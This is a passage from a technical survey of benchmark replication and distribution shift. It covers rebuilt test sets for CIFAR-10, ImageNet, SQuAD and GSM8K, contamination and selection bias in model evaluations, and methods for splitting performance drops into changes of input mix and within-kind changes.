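CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures sorted by search keyword. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and drew new images from the most common keywords in the same proportions. One of them picked suitable images, as student labellers had done for CIFAR-10, and another checked the picks, as the original researchers had done. They removed near-duplicates and ran no model on the new images until the set was finished.

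For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues collected photographs from the image site Flickr, as the original makers had, and from about the same years. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 photographs and selected the ones that showed a given object. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency. The researchers then chose ten images for each class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

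| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the rebuilt set | about 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Models' accuracy on the original set | 83% to 98% | 21% to 83% |
| Drop on the rebuilt set | 3 to 15 points | 11 to 14 points |
| Slope of new accuracy against original | 1.69 | 1.11 |
| 95% interval for the slope | 1.63 to 1.76 | 1.07 to 1.19 |

Every model lost accuracy, but the rankings barely changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, falling from 98.4% to 95.5%. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and dropped to third place, nearly tied with the new leader. The slope of new accuracy against original accuracy was above one for both datasets, so later models lost less than early ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that adaptivity was an unlikely explanation for the drops and that the new images were probably slightly harder.

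They showed how easily that can happen by building three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of photographs. They removed wrongly labelled images from all three and varied only how they used selection frequency to choose which images to keep.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
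| Any image with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The most frequently selected images | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule moved average accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the gap between the weakest and strongest of nearly all the tested neural networks newer than AlexNet (2012). One detail of the collection procedure can therefore produce a distribution gap as large as the observed drop.

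A rebuilt test set can be harder for the systems being tested even when people label it just as accurately and a classifier can barely tell it from the original. Common networks lost about 8 points on the new CIFAR-10 set. But nine graduate students labelled the images that were hardest for models in both sets, and on average they did 0.8 points better on the new ones. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell original images from new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

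### Why matching on noisy ratings made the new set harder

The rule that matched the original frequencies still selected images that were harder to recognise than the originals. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's selection frequency from about ten workers, so every estimate contained some chance error. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their images for quality, while the new candidates came from an unfiltered pool with many unclear photographs. If an original image and a new candidate both have an estimate of 75%, the new one's estimate is more likely to be too high.

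Engstrom and colleagues use two piles of coins to explain the problem. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads all ten times, about one in a thousand. These have the same recorded flips as the rigged coins, but only about half will land heads on the next flip. This is the winner's curse again, with test images in place of systems. The recorded flips can't reveal it because they were used to choose which coins to keep.

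Using more raters per image reduces the problem but never removes it. In a simple model by Engstrom and colleagues, the matched set is a mixture of images distributed like the originals and images distributed like the unfiltered pool. With *n* raters per image, the share distributed like the originals is *n*/(*n* + *c*), where *c* depends on how varied the pool is. If *c* is 4, the share distributed like the unfiltered pool is 29% with ten raters and 9% with forty.

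Engstrom and colleagues had forty new workers rate each of the real images to measure the effect. In the original ratings, the new set's average selection frequency was 2 points higher than the old set's (73% versus 71%). In the new ratings, it was 4.5 points lower (80.7% versus 85.2%). Both figures probably rose because the new workers were more carefully screened. But the bias also appears in the original data. When they repeated the matching with half of the original raters, that half overestimated the chosen images' selection frequency by 2 to 3 points compared with the other half.

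They then reweighted the new images to match the original images' selection frequencies. Using the forty ratings without correcting for noise cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. A statistical model that allowed for the noise remaining in the forty ratings cut the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. Biased matching therefore accounted for about 8 of the 11.7 points.

The remaining 3.6 points may include both adaptivity and distribution shift, and Engstrom and colleagues say they can't separate the two without knowing true accuracy on the original distribution. They also identify a bias they did not correct. The original images passed two rounds of human judgement, years apart, while the new ones passed only the later round. If the standards differed between rounds, the original images would be easier for that reason alone.

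### How a shift alone can push the slope above one

After the correction, the ImageNet slope was 1.01 ± 0.09, so it was no longer clearly above one. How much this weakens the case against adaptivity depends on the slope a shift alone would produce. Recht and colleagues offer a model for calculating that slope, though they present it as an illustration and not as the true explanation.

In the model, each image has a difficulty *t*, and each system has a skill *s*. The system classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(*s* − *t*), where Φ is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Φ(*s* − *t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable plus *t* falls below *s*. That sum is itself normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1, so the system's accuracy on the whole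 set is

$$A = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Applying the inverse of Φ to an accuracy gives its probit, which is zero at 50%, 0.52 at 70% and 1.28 at 90%. Since the probit is a linear function of skill on both sets, the two probits are linearly related:

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{orig}}) + v, \qquad u=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+1}{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \quad v=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}.$$

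The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the original and new test sets. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, *u* is 1 and *v* is negative, so every system's accuracy drops by the same amount on the probit scale.

The same drop in probits is a smaller drop in percentage points near 100%. The following example is calculated independently from the model and was not published by Recht and colleagues. Suppose that *u* is 1, *v* is −0.4, and no score is inflated. A system that scores 70% on the original set scores 55% on the new one, and a system that scores 90% on the original scores 81%. The second system's lead grows from 20 points to 26, so the slope is 1.3. Harder images alone therefore produce a slope above one, and scores may be inflated even when the slope is exactly one.

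Now suppose that the second system's 90% includes 2 points of inflation, so its true accuracy is 88%. It then gets 78% on the new set, and the slope is still about 1.16. The slope would not fall to one until the inflation reached about 4 points, so checking only whether the slope is below one would miss any smaller inflation.

A better check is to compare the scores with what a pure shift predicts. The table does this for the seven CIFAR-10 models in Recht and colleagues' main results. The predictions are also an independent calculation, with *u* set to 1 and *v* to −0.45 for every model.

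| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy on the rebuilt set | Prediction from the shift alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| VGG-15 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 84.8% |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.0% |

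A single number predicts all seven new scores to within half a point, so the slope of 1.69 needs no further explanation. The fit is also better evidence against growing inflation than the slope is. One extra point of inflation in the top model's score would have lowered its predicted score from 95.5% to 93.2%, which is outside the 95% interval for the model's measured accuracy.

This check assumes that *u* is 1, but nobody has measured how varied the difficulties are. If the new images varied less in difficulty, *u* would be above 1, and the top model's true new score should have been higher than the table predicts. Inflation could then have cancelled out the difference. The corrected ImageNet figures leave the question more open. If the remaining 3.6 points came entirely from a shift with *u* = 1, the slope would be about 1.05. The interval around 1.01 includes that value, but also slopes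 that would mean a few points of inflation in the best models.

### Whether tuning could have inflated every model equally

Comparing early models with late ones can reveal inflation only if it differs between them. Recht and colleagues concede that any tuning on the test set might cause a roughly constant drop. That could happen if most of the inflation came from early design choices that later models inherited. The rankings would hold and the slope would not fall, but every score would be too high. They write that testing for this probably requires a test set truly drawn from the original distribution.

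An unchanged ranking is weak evidence for the same reason. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public language models on the original questions of four benchmarks and again on paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997. Their method can detect uneven contamination. When they trained a model on the GSM8K test questions and ranked it among the others, it placed 17 positions lower on the paraphrases than on the originals. They conclude that contamination is largely uniform among public models and raises all their scores together. But the ranking would be just as stable if none of the models were contaminated, so the correlation shows only that the models don't differ much in how contaminated they are.

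For CIFAR-10, a follow-up experiment by Recht and colleagues comes close to a test on fresh same-source items. They divided the original training images into five parts and retrained three network designs five times, each time using one part as the test set and adding the original test images to the training data. VGG-15 scored 93.6% on the original test set and between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five parts, but 84.9% on the rebuilt set. The other two designs showed the same pattern. If years of tuning had fitted the designs to peculiarities of the original test images, the networks should have scored lower on the five parts than on the original test set.

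The images in the five parts weren't completely fresh, because developers had trained on them for years and may have tuned on some of them. But if scores on the original test images alone had been inflated by a constant 8 points, the difference would have been obvious. The size of the test set also makes such inflation unlikely. A score of 93% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.26 points, so even picking the best of 10,000 equally good models would inflate the score by only about one point. Adaptive tuning could in theory inflate it more, but the worst case is unlikely because the models are similar.

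### The SQuAD replication

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, did the same for language by rebuilding the test set of SQuAD, a benchmark in which a system reads a Wikipedia passage and marks the words that answer a question. They drew 48 new articles from the list of 10,000 that SQuAD's creators had used, took the text from around June 2016, when the benchmark was published, and gave crowdworkers nearly the same instructions as the original ones. They then ran more than 100 models from the public leaderboard in their original configurations. The score is F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

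The original and new scores differed by only 1.5 points on average. Inflation and a harder test set would each add to the drop, so a drop this small limits the size of both. Inflation could be large only if the new questions were easier and offset it.

The slope, however, was 0.92, and adaptive overfitting predicts a slope below 1. XLNet, the top model, lost 2.7 points, while a much weaker model lost 0.7. Miller and colleagues see no evidence of overfitting, because the points follow a straight line and don't flatten at the top. Their human baseline gives a better reason to doubt overfitting. Members of the team answered about 1,000 questions from each test set, and their average also fell by 2.7 points, from 95.1 to 92.4. Nobody had chosen these people for their SQuAD scores, so they are a fixed comparison at XLNet's level. Their drop suggests that the new set is slightly harder for anyone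 near the top, perhaps because its reference answers are less consistent. It also makes it unlikely that the total drop was small because the new questions were easier.

SQuAD also allowed a more direct comparison, because its original collection included both a development set published with answers and a hidden test set. Developers chose between models on the development set for years, yet scores on the two sets match closely. The only three exceptions are models trained directly on the development set. The test set wasn't entirely unused, because developers could see their leaderboard scores, but it is still closer to a sealed split than any rebuilt set.

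Miller and colleagues used the same procedure to make test sets from New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. The average drops were 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points, and the slopes were 1.02, 1.19 and 1.36. The researchers changed the source of the text on purpose, so the main cause of the drops is known. The slope rises with the size of the drop, as it does in the probit model when test items are harder.

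### GSM1k and Retro-Misconceptions

A language model's training data may include the original test questions, so a drop on a rebuilt set can include the effect of contamination as well as selection bias. This was mostly not a problem for the image classifiers, which had all trained on a fixed training set.

The best-known rebuilt set for language models is GSM1k, which copies the style of the school-arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 2,108 problems without help from language models. After checking the answers and general quality, they kept 1,205 whose answers were similar in size to those in GSM8K. They also matched the number of steps the problems required.

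GSM1k and GSM8K seem similar in difficulty. When people were shown five problems, one of them from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Some models still scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

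A difference in difficulty can't easily explain why models with similar GSM8K scores had such different drops. Selection is also unlikely to explain 8 points by itself. GSM8K's test set has about 1,300 problems, so picking the best of 100 equally good models with 70% accuracy would add about 3 points at most. Contamination fits better, and models that gave the text of the GSM8K problems a higher probability tended to have larger drops. That relationship was moderate (squared rank correlation of 0.36) and leaves much of the variation between models unexplained.

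The leading models' good results are harder to interpret. Scores near 100% leave little room for a drop, and a set that lowers one model's score from 70% to 63% would lower another's from 95% only to about 93%. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. They doubt that Mistral kept only its largest model free of contamination, and think it more likely that a strong model can solve new problems even if it has seen the old ones. If so, a model can show no drop even if its training data were contaminated.

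The fixed comparators in this study solved too few problems to show whether the two sets differ in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which had trained only on data from before GSM8K's release, and found little difference between the sets. But a difference in difficulty would barely change accuracy that is already near zero. On the probit scale, a shift that lowers accuracy from 70% to 59% lowers it from 2% to 1%.

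Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, faced the same limit when they rebuilt part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They required the new set, Retro-Misconceptions, to pass four tests of similarity to the original. Models from before TruthfulQA's release had to do equally well on both sets, a trained classifier and human judges each had to be unable to tell the sets apart, and the questions in both sets had to have a similar spread of meanings. The new set passed all four tests. Some of the twenty newer models they tested scored as much as 16 points lower on it than on the original.

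The similarity tests are too weak to support Haimes and colleagues' claim to have shown conclusively that model development has exploited the benchmark. Passing means only that the tests found no significant difference. For two of the three older models, the margin of error on the difference between the sets was 7 to 8 points either way, so the tests could have missed a moderate difference in difficulty. The classifier was right 53.7% of the time, about as often as the one that failed to detect the harder images in the rebuilt CIFAR-10. A 16-point drop probably includes some inflation, but the study can't separate the effect of leaked questions from the effect of choosing models by their TruthfulQA scores.

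They also had to leave out much of the benchmark, because that part was filtered using a version of GPT-3 that is no longer available. TruthfulQA's makers had written questions and discarded those that the model answered correctly, and nobody can now repeat that step. Rebuilt sets can also go out of date. Parts of Retro-Misconceptions became available online in January 2024, and Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on both.

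### Tests split by date

Recurring competitions and online forums provide new items without the need to rebuild a benchmark. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) ran language models on mathematics competitions soon after each was held, before the problems could enter the models' training data. They report strong signs of contamination in the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school competition that many developers use as a benchmark. Their definition of contamination includes choosing models or hyperparameters by their benchmark score, so the finding covers selection bias as well as leaked problems. Differences in difficulty between competitions can add to the effect of either.

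AIME scores are also imprecise because one year's competition has only 30 problems. Balunovic and colleagues have each model answer every problem four times and treat the 120 answers as independent. For a model with 90% accuracy, the resulting 95% interval is about 5 points either way. If a model always gave the same answer to the same problem, the interval for its accuracy on similar problems would be 11 points either way. The true interval is between the two, so a single model's drop from one year to the next can easily be due to chance.

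In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), three models averaged higher marks on proofs from competitions held before their training cutoffs than on proofs from later ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest advantage, 14%. All three did better on earlier problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the effect was mixed or reversed on two other competitions. Exposure to old problems should not make a model worse at them, so the reversals suggest that difficulty changed from year to year.

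Scores that change smoothly with problems' release dates don't rule out contamination either. *InteractBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming problems, averages six models' scores over all problems released since a given year and reports no sudden fall as that year moves forward. Each average includes all the later problems, which smooths out any sudden change. Leaks spread over many years also wouldn't produce a sudden fall.

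The wording of questions can also affect whether a decline appears. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, used a language model to transform problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark on which models do worse on problems published after their training cutoffs. The decline disappeared, although the underlying problems were the same. The rewriting may have stopped models from recognising problems they had memorised, or changed the difficulty of old and new problems by different amounts. In either case, finding no decline on a rewritten benchmark is weak evidence that a model has not seen the source material.

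Comparing models with different training cutoffs could help, but only if the models are similar in ability. Xiao and Cheng tried to estimate contamination by comparing models released before and after a benchmark. In one dataset, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no models from before their release. In a larger one, the older models were few and weak, and the estimated effect on GSM8K changed sign depending on how they weighted the questions. They got a stable estimate only for a benchmark released midway through the models' release dates, where older and newer models overlapped in ability.

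*Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of puzzles that people posted online, shows how a model with a late cutoff can serve as a check. All nine models in one analysis did worse on puzzles posted after April 2026 than on those from 2020 or earlier, by 6 to 24 points. Contamination of the old puzzles could produce this pattern, but three of the models have stated cutoffs of June 2026, so for them the recent puzzles aren't reliably new. One of these, Grok 4.7, had the largest drop, from 56.5% to 32.0%. Its cutoff can't explain that drop, so the recent puzzles are probably harder, at least for some models. Old puzzles have also had more years to be copied around the web, so they may appear more often in a model's training data even when the data also include the recent ones.

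## Measuring the effect of changed inputs with the system held fixed

Once a team has scored a system on fresh items from the benchmark's source, any further drop in use is the distribution gap, apart from sampling error. The team can split this gap into the effect of a different mix of inputs and the effect of lower success on inputs of the same kind. If the mix changed, the team may only have needed to give hard cases more weight when it chose a system. If success fell on inputs of the same kind, either the cases differ in some way the team hasn't recorded or the right answers have changed.

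The measurement takes five steps:

1. Freeze the system, including its prompt, tools and settings.
2. Score it on fresh same-source items, such as the sealed part of a split.
3. Draw a random sample of cases from use and grade them by the same rule.
4. Sort both sets into the same kinds by topic, length, language or anything else that the team can determine before the system answers.
5. Calculate what the system would have scored in use if its success rate on each kind had stayed the same.

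The team should decide how to sort inputs into kinds before it sees any scores. If it tries many ways of sorting and reports the most striking result, it is again selecting a result that is partly due to luck. It also can't define "hard" inputs as the ones this system got wrong, because every failure would then be a hard case by definition.

### The mix and within-kind split

Suppose 80% of a benchmark's items are easy and 20% are hard. The frozen system solves 85% of the fresh easy items and 50% of the fresh hard ones, so it scores 78%. In use, half the cases are easy and half are hard. At the same success rates the system would score 67.5%, but it actually scores 62%. The changed mix accounts for 10.5 of the 16 lost points, and lower success on cases of the same difficulty accounts for the other 5.5.

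In general, let *p* be a kind's share of the benchmark and *q* its share of use, and let *a* and *b* be the system's success rates on that kind in the two places. Then

$$A_D - A_{D'} = \underbrace{\sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,a_k}_{\text{change of mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_k q_k\,(a_k - b_k)}_{\text{change within kinds}}.$$

A team can estimate the mix term without grading any answers from use, because all it needs from use is how often each kind of case occurs. It can measure those shares on thousands of logged cases and save its grading for the within-kind term, which is much harder to estimate precisely. With 1,000 fresh items and 400 graded cases, the 95% interval in the example is about 3 points either way for the mix term and nearly 6 for the within-kind term, so its 5.5 points could still be chance. Grading 2,000 cases would narrow the within-kind interval only to about 4 points either way,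 because only 200 of the fresh items are hard.

The split describes the winner alone. Whether its rivals would have lost as much is a separate question.

### Why the success rates must come from fresh items

A team without fresh items might estimate the success rates on easy and hard items from the selection set. Suppose the winner scored 82% there, 4 points above its true 78%. Chance moves scores most when success is near 50%, so if the candidates are equally good, selection inflates the rate on hard items about twice as much as on easy ones. The selection-set rates would then average 88.4% on easy items and 56.6% on hard ones, which would lead the team to predict 72.5% in use.

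| Part of the 20-point drop from 82% to 62% | Rates from fresh items | Rates from the selection set |
|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | 4.0 | not measured |
| Change of mix | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Change within kinds | 5.5 | 10.5 |

The second calculation counts all of the selection bias as shift, which nearly doubles the within-kind term. The term grows by 5 points, more than the 4 points of bias, because the hard cases, whose rate was the most inflated, are more common in use. The team would then look for a change in its cases twice as large as the real one.

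### Changing the mix first or the success rates first

The formula changes the mix first, at the old success rates, but a team could just as well change the rates first. Suppose the success rates in use are 82% on easy cases and 42% on hard ones. Switching to these rates while keeping the benchmark's mix lowers the overall success rate by 4 points. Changing the mix afterwards lowers it by another 12, because the difference between easy and hard cases has widened from 35 points to 40.

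The two causes add up to 16 points in either order. The 1.5 points that move from one cause to the other arise only because both changes happened, and more data wouldn't settle which cause they belong to. Averaging the two orders gives a single answer (11.25 and 4.75), but splitting the 1.5 points evenly is a convention. Reporting both orders is more informative because it shows that the mix is the larger cause either way.

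### When the benchmark and use barely overlap

Reweighting the fresh items to match the mix of easy and hard items in use also gives the predicted average score of 67.5%. Each easy item gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each hard item a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. When there are too many combinations of features to count the share of each, a team can instead train a domain classifier, a model that predicts from an item's features whether it came from the benchmark or from use. If both samples are the same size and the classifier gives an item a probability π of coming from use, the item's weight is π/(1 − π).

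Reweighting is unreliable when a kind of input is common in use but rare on the benchmark. If that kind makes up half of use and 1% of the benchmark, each such item gets a weight of 50, and ten of 1,000 fresh items account for half the weight in the predicted score. If the benchmark has no such items, it provides no success rate to reweight.

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky get round this by comparing success only where the two sets overlap. They define a shared distribution of inputs,

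$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is high for inputs that are common in both places and zero for inputs that one of them lacks. Their method, called DISDE, then goes from the benchmark to use in three moves. It changes the benchmark's inputs to the shared ones at the benchmark's success rates, switches to the success rates in use while keeping the shared inputs, and finally changes the shared inputs to those in use. The middle move measures the within-kind change, and the other two together measure the change of mix.

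In the example, the shared distribution is 68% easy and 32% hard. The score falls from 78% to 73.9%, then to 69.3%, and finally to 62%, so the result lies between the results from the two simple orders.

| Method | Change of mix | Change within kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| Success rates first | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Shared distribution | 11.4 | 4.6 |

The weights here also come from the domain classifier. When the two samples are the same size, an item's weight is the probability that the classifier gives to its belonging to the other set. These weights never exceed one, but if the sets hardly overlap, few items will have a substantial weight.

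The within-kind term then describes only the overlap. If the system fails on a new kind of case that appears in use, the loss is counted in the last move, whatever caused the failure. Cai et al. also warn that how the loss is divided between the two mix terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so it's safer to use their sum. If the sets have no inputs in common, the method gives no answer.

### From West Virginia to Maryland

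The main example in the same paper is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. The researchers trained it on people in West Virginia, where it was right for 70% of people it had not seen, and then applied it in Maryland, where it was right for 61%. Most of the drop, 6.3 points (standard error about 1 point), came from the within-kind term, meaning that the model predicted less accurately in Maryland for people with the same recorded characteristics. The two mix terms accounted for only 0.8 and 1.4 points.

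The researchers knew why, because they had deliberately left education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, it scored 70% in Maryland as well. The within-kind change had come from a different mix of education levels, which the original model didn't have as a feature.

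The same could be true of the easy and hard cases. Suppose half the benchmark's hard items are short, with 70% success, and half are long, with 30%. If 70% of the hard cases in use are long, success on hard cases falls from 50% to 42%, even though the system's success rate at each length is unchanged. A team that recorded length would count this drop as a change of mix. The split therefore depends on which features the team recorded, and a large within-kind term is a reason to look for a missing feature.

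An experiment with satellite images shows how much the choice of features can change the result. It compared two land-use classifiers, both trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. Each network's internal features were used in place of recorded kinds. The standard network lost 7.4 points, all from the change in the mix of images. The other network, which had been trained to represent old and new images alike, lost 7.0 points, of which 5.3 came from the within-kind term. That training had mostly removed the change of mix visible in the features, but the new images were no easier to classify.

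### How clinical researchers separate patients from models

Researchers who test medical prediction models have long had the same problem. A model that predicts deaths after head injury may distinguish less well between patients who will die and those who will survive in a new hospital, either because its predicted risks are wrong there or because the new patients are more alike. The usual measure of how well a model does this is the c-statistic, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. If all patients are about equally ill, even a correct model will have a low c-statistic.

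Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, describe a benchmark value for the c-statistic that the model would have on the new patients if its predicted risks were right. To calculate it, one simulates each patient's outcome from the predicted risk, at least 100 times, and computes the c-statistic on the simulated outcomes. The change from the original c-statistic to this value reflects the difference in patients, and the change from this value to the observed c-statistic reflects errors in the model.

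| Case | Original c-statistic | Expected if the risks were right | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: more varied patients, weaker predictor | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Simulation: more similar patients, same predictor | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Brain-injury study SLIN | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Brain-injury study SAP | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

In the first row, the model is wrong for the new patients, but the score doesn't drop because their greater variety hides the error. In the second row, the score falls even though the model is still right for the new patients. The last two rows come from a model of six-month mortality that Nieboer and colleagues tested in 14 other studies. The score drops by almost the same amount in SLIN and SAP, but differences in the patients explain most of the drop in SLIN, while in SAP an easier mix of patients hides a larger error in the model.

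They also tried a permutation test that looks only at the change in the c-statistic. It flagged the incorrect model in the first simulation in 1% to 3% of samples, and the correct model in the second in 18% to 39%. A team that judges a system only by whether its performance drops significantly will miss some broken systems and flag some sound ones.

Retraining can't always fix a model that is wrong in this sense. In the first simulation, refitting the model to the new patients also gave 0.92, because the single predictor had become less informative. The method also needs a predicted probability for every case, which limits its use outside medicine, where many systems, such as chat assistants, don't supply one.

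Before making this comparison, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, measure how much the new patients differ from the original ones, for instance with a model that predicts which group a patient belongs to (a domain classifier). They applied the framework to a model for diagnosing deep venous thrombosis, using three new groups of patients. One group tested only whether the original result could be repeated, while the other two tested whether the model transfers to different patients. The model did adequately in all three, and without the first step a reader might have counted them as equally strong tests of transfer.

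### Drops that affect only some of the cases

An average can also hide a severe drop in one part of the population. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* introduces the SHIFT framework, which searches for such groups. SHIFT changes the inputs first and the outcomes second, so for the whole population it would give the 10.5 and 5.5 from the example. It then tests whether either change lowered any subgroup's performance by more than a set threshold. The user chooses the threshold and the minimum subgroup size in advance so that the test doesn't flag trivial changes.

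SHIFT searches one part of the data for the worst-affected subgroup, then tests that subgroup on the rest. Using the same data for both steps would exaggerate the subgroup's drop in performance, because the subgroup would be selected partly for chance errors (the winner's curse).

If a subgroup fails the test, SHIFT checks which recorded variables could explain the drop. It keeps every variable that the data don't rule out, so a small sample can leave many candidates. SHIFT can also easily miss small effects. In one simulation with 8,000 cases from each source, it detected a planted change in a subgroup's outcomes 56% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for two standard tests.

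A model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital was 6.1 points less accurate at a hospital serving poorer patients than at the academic hospital where it was trained. In a subgroup with 42% of the new patients, accuracy fell by 15.4 points. SHIFT identified the same variable, the number of emergency visits, as an explanation for both the changed inputs and the changed outcomes. The researchers therefore suspected that the variable meant something different at each hospital, and found that the hospitals extracted it from their records differently. After they corrected this, the test for changed inputs no longer found a significant drop in accuracy in any subgroup.

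In the other case, a model predicting public health insurance lost 13.7 points of accuracy when moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. Updating it only for the subgroup and variables that SHIFT identified raised its c-statistic from 0.69 to 0.75, compared with 0.73 for retraining it on everyone. The intervals for 0.75 and 0.73 overlap, so the advantage over retraining on everyone is uncertain.

### Estimating performance before labels arrive

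A team may not know for weeks whether the system was right. A subscriber counts as lost only after failing to renew, and a loan may take years to default. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use older cases with known outcomes to estimate current performance in the meantime.

If the logs show that users have become less active, the users may have changed, or a fault in the data pipeline may be recording active users as inactive. Reweighting assumes that the users have changed. Leest and colleagues tested it on a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. They scored the model by F1, which combines the share of its warnings that are correct with the share of leavers it catches. When users really were less active, reweighting estimated F1 to within 0.01 on average. When a fault set the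 activity of half the users to zero, the average error was 0.16, compared with 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed. The error was larger because reweighting treated active users who were wrongly recorded as inactive as people about to leave.

The method handles the two sources separately. It first damages the old, labelled cases in the way the pipeline is damaging the new ones, for example by deleting ages at the rate at which they are now missing. It then reweights the old cases using only features that the fault didn't affect, runs the model on them and scores the result. Repeating the calculation without one of the faults shows roughly how much repairing it would help. With missing-data faults in the subscriber data, the average error in estimated accuracy was 13.5 points when assuming no change, 4.9 with reweighting and 3.0 with the combined method. For estimating F1 on loan defaults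 with the same faults, though, assuming no change was slightly more accurate than the combined method.

These are favourable conditions, because the researchers created the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, told the method about each one. A more serious limit appears in a twelve-week illustration where outcomes arrived after 37 days. In week 8 the model's performance dropped sharply, with or without the added faults, and the method missed it. The share of users who left had nearly doubled in a week. Leest and colleagues don't establish why, but if similar users had become more likely to leave, the method couldn't have detected the change, because it uses the old cases to estimate how likely a given kind of user is to leave.

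In the earlier example, a method without current labels can produce the 67.5% but not the 62%. It estimates how a change of mix or a recording fault should affect the score, but detecting the within-kind change requires graded cases from use.

### Labels that arrive late or selectively

The first labels to arrive may not represent the rest. In data on completed loans, the most recently issued are all loans that ended early, through default or quick repayment. To limit this problem, Leest and colleagues used only the first 24 months of their evaluation period for loans. A team that compares last month's resolved cases with the benchmark should likewise wait until most cases from that month have an outcome, or compare cases of the same age.

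Selective grading can cause a larger error. Suppose a support team grades the cases that customers complain about and a few others, so that a failure is twice as likely to be graded as a success. A system with 62% success would then appear to have 45%. The extra 17 points would look like a within-kind drop, and sorting by topic or length wouldn't remove them, because the grading depends on the outcome. If the team knows how likely each case was to be graded, it can weight the graded cases by the inverse of that probability. Otherwise it needs a random sample, even a small one. In the earlier example, 400 random cases gave a usable estimate of the mix term and a rough one of the within-kind term. Grading 40,000 complaints instead would reduce the random error but leave the bias.

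### Features that no one recorded

Reweighting corrects only for features that someone measured. This seriously limits it for text, because any list of features, or any numerical summary that a model computes, leaves out some of what a reader would notice. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) tested how much this matters, using GPT-4.1 and MATH, a set of school competition problems. They reweighted GPT-4.1's results on MATH to predict its performance on two altered versions of the problems, one with superficial changes and one that requires different reasoning to solve. They also used a second model to predict GPT-4.1's errors from the text.

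The prediction was too optimistic for both versions, and more so for the one with different reasoning. Most of the text representations tested barely distinguished that version from the original, so the weights were nearly equal and reweighting changed almost nothing. A domain classifier's failure to distinguish two sets is therefore weak evidence that they are equally hard, as the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images also showed.

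Part of the optimism may instead come from contamination. Lin and colleagues expected MATH to be in GPT-4.1's training data, which would raise the starting score in a way that reweighting the problems cannot remove. Starting from the selection set causes the same error.

To allow for what the features miss, Lin and colleagues give an upper limit on the resulting bias:

$$|\text{bias}| \;\le\; \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu .$$

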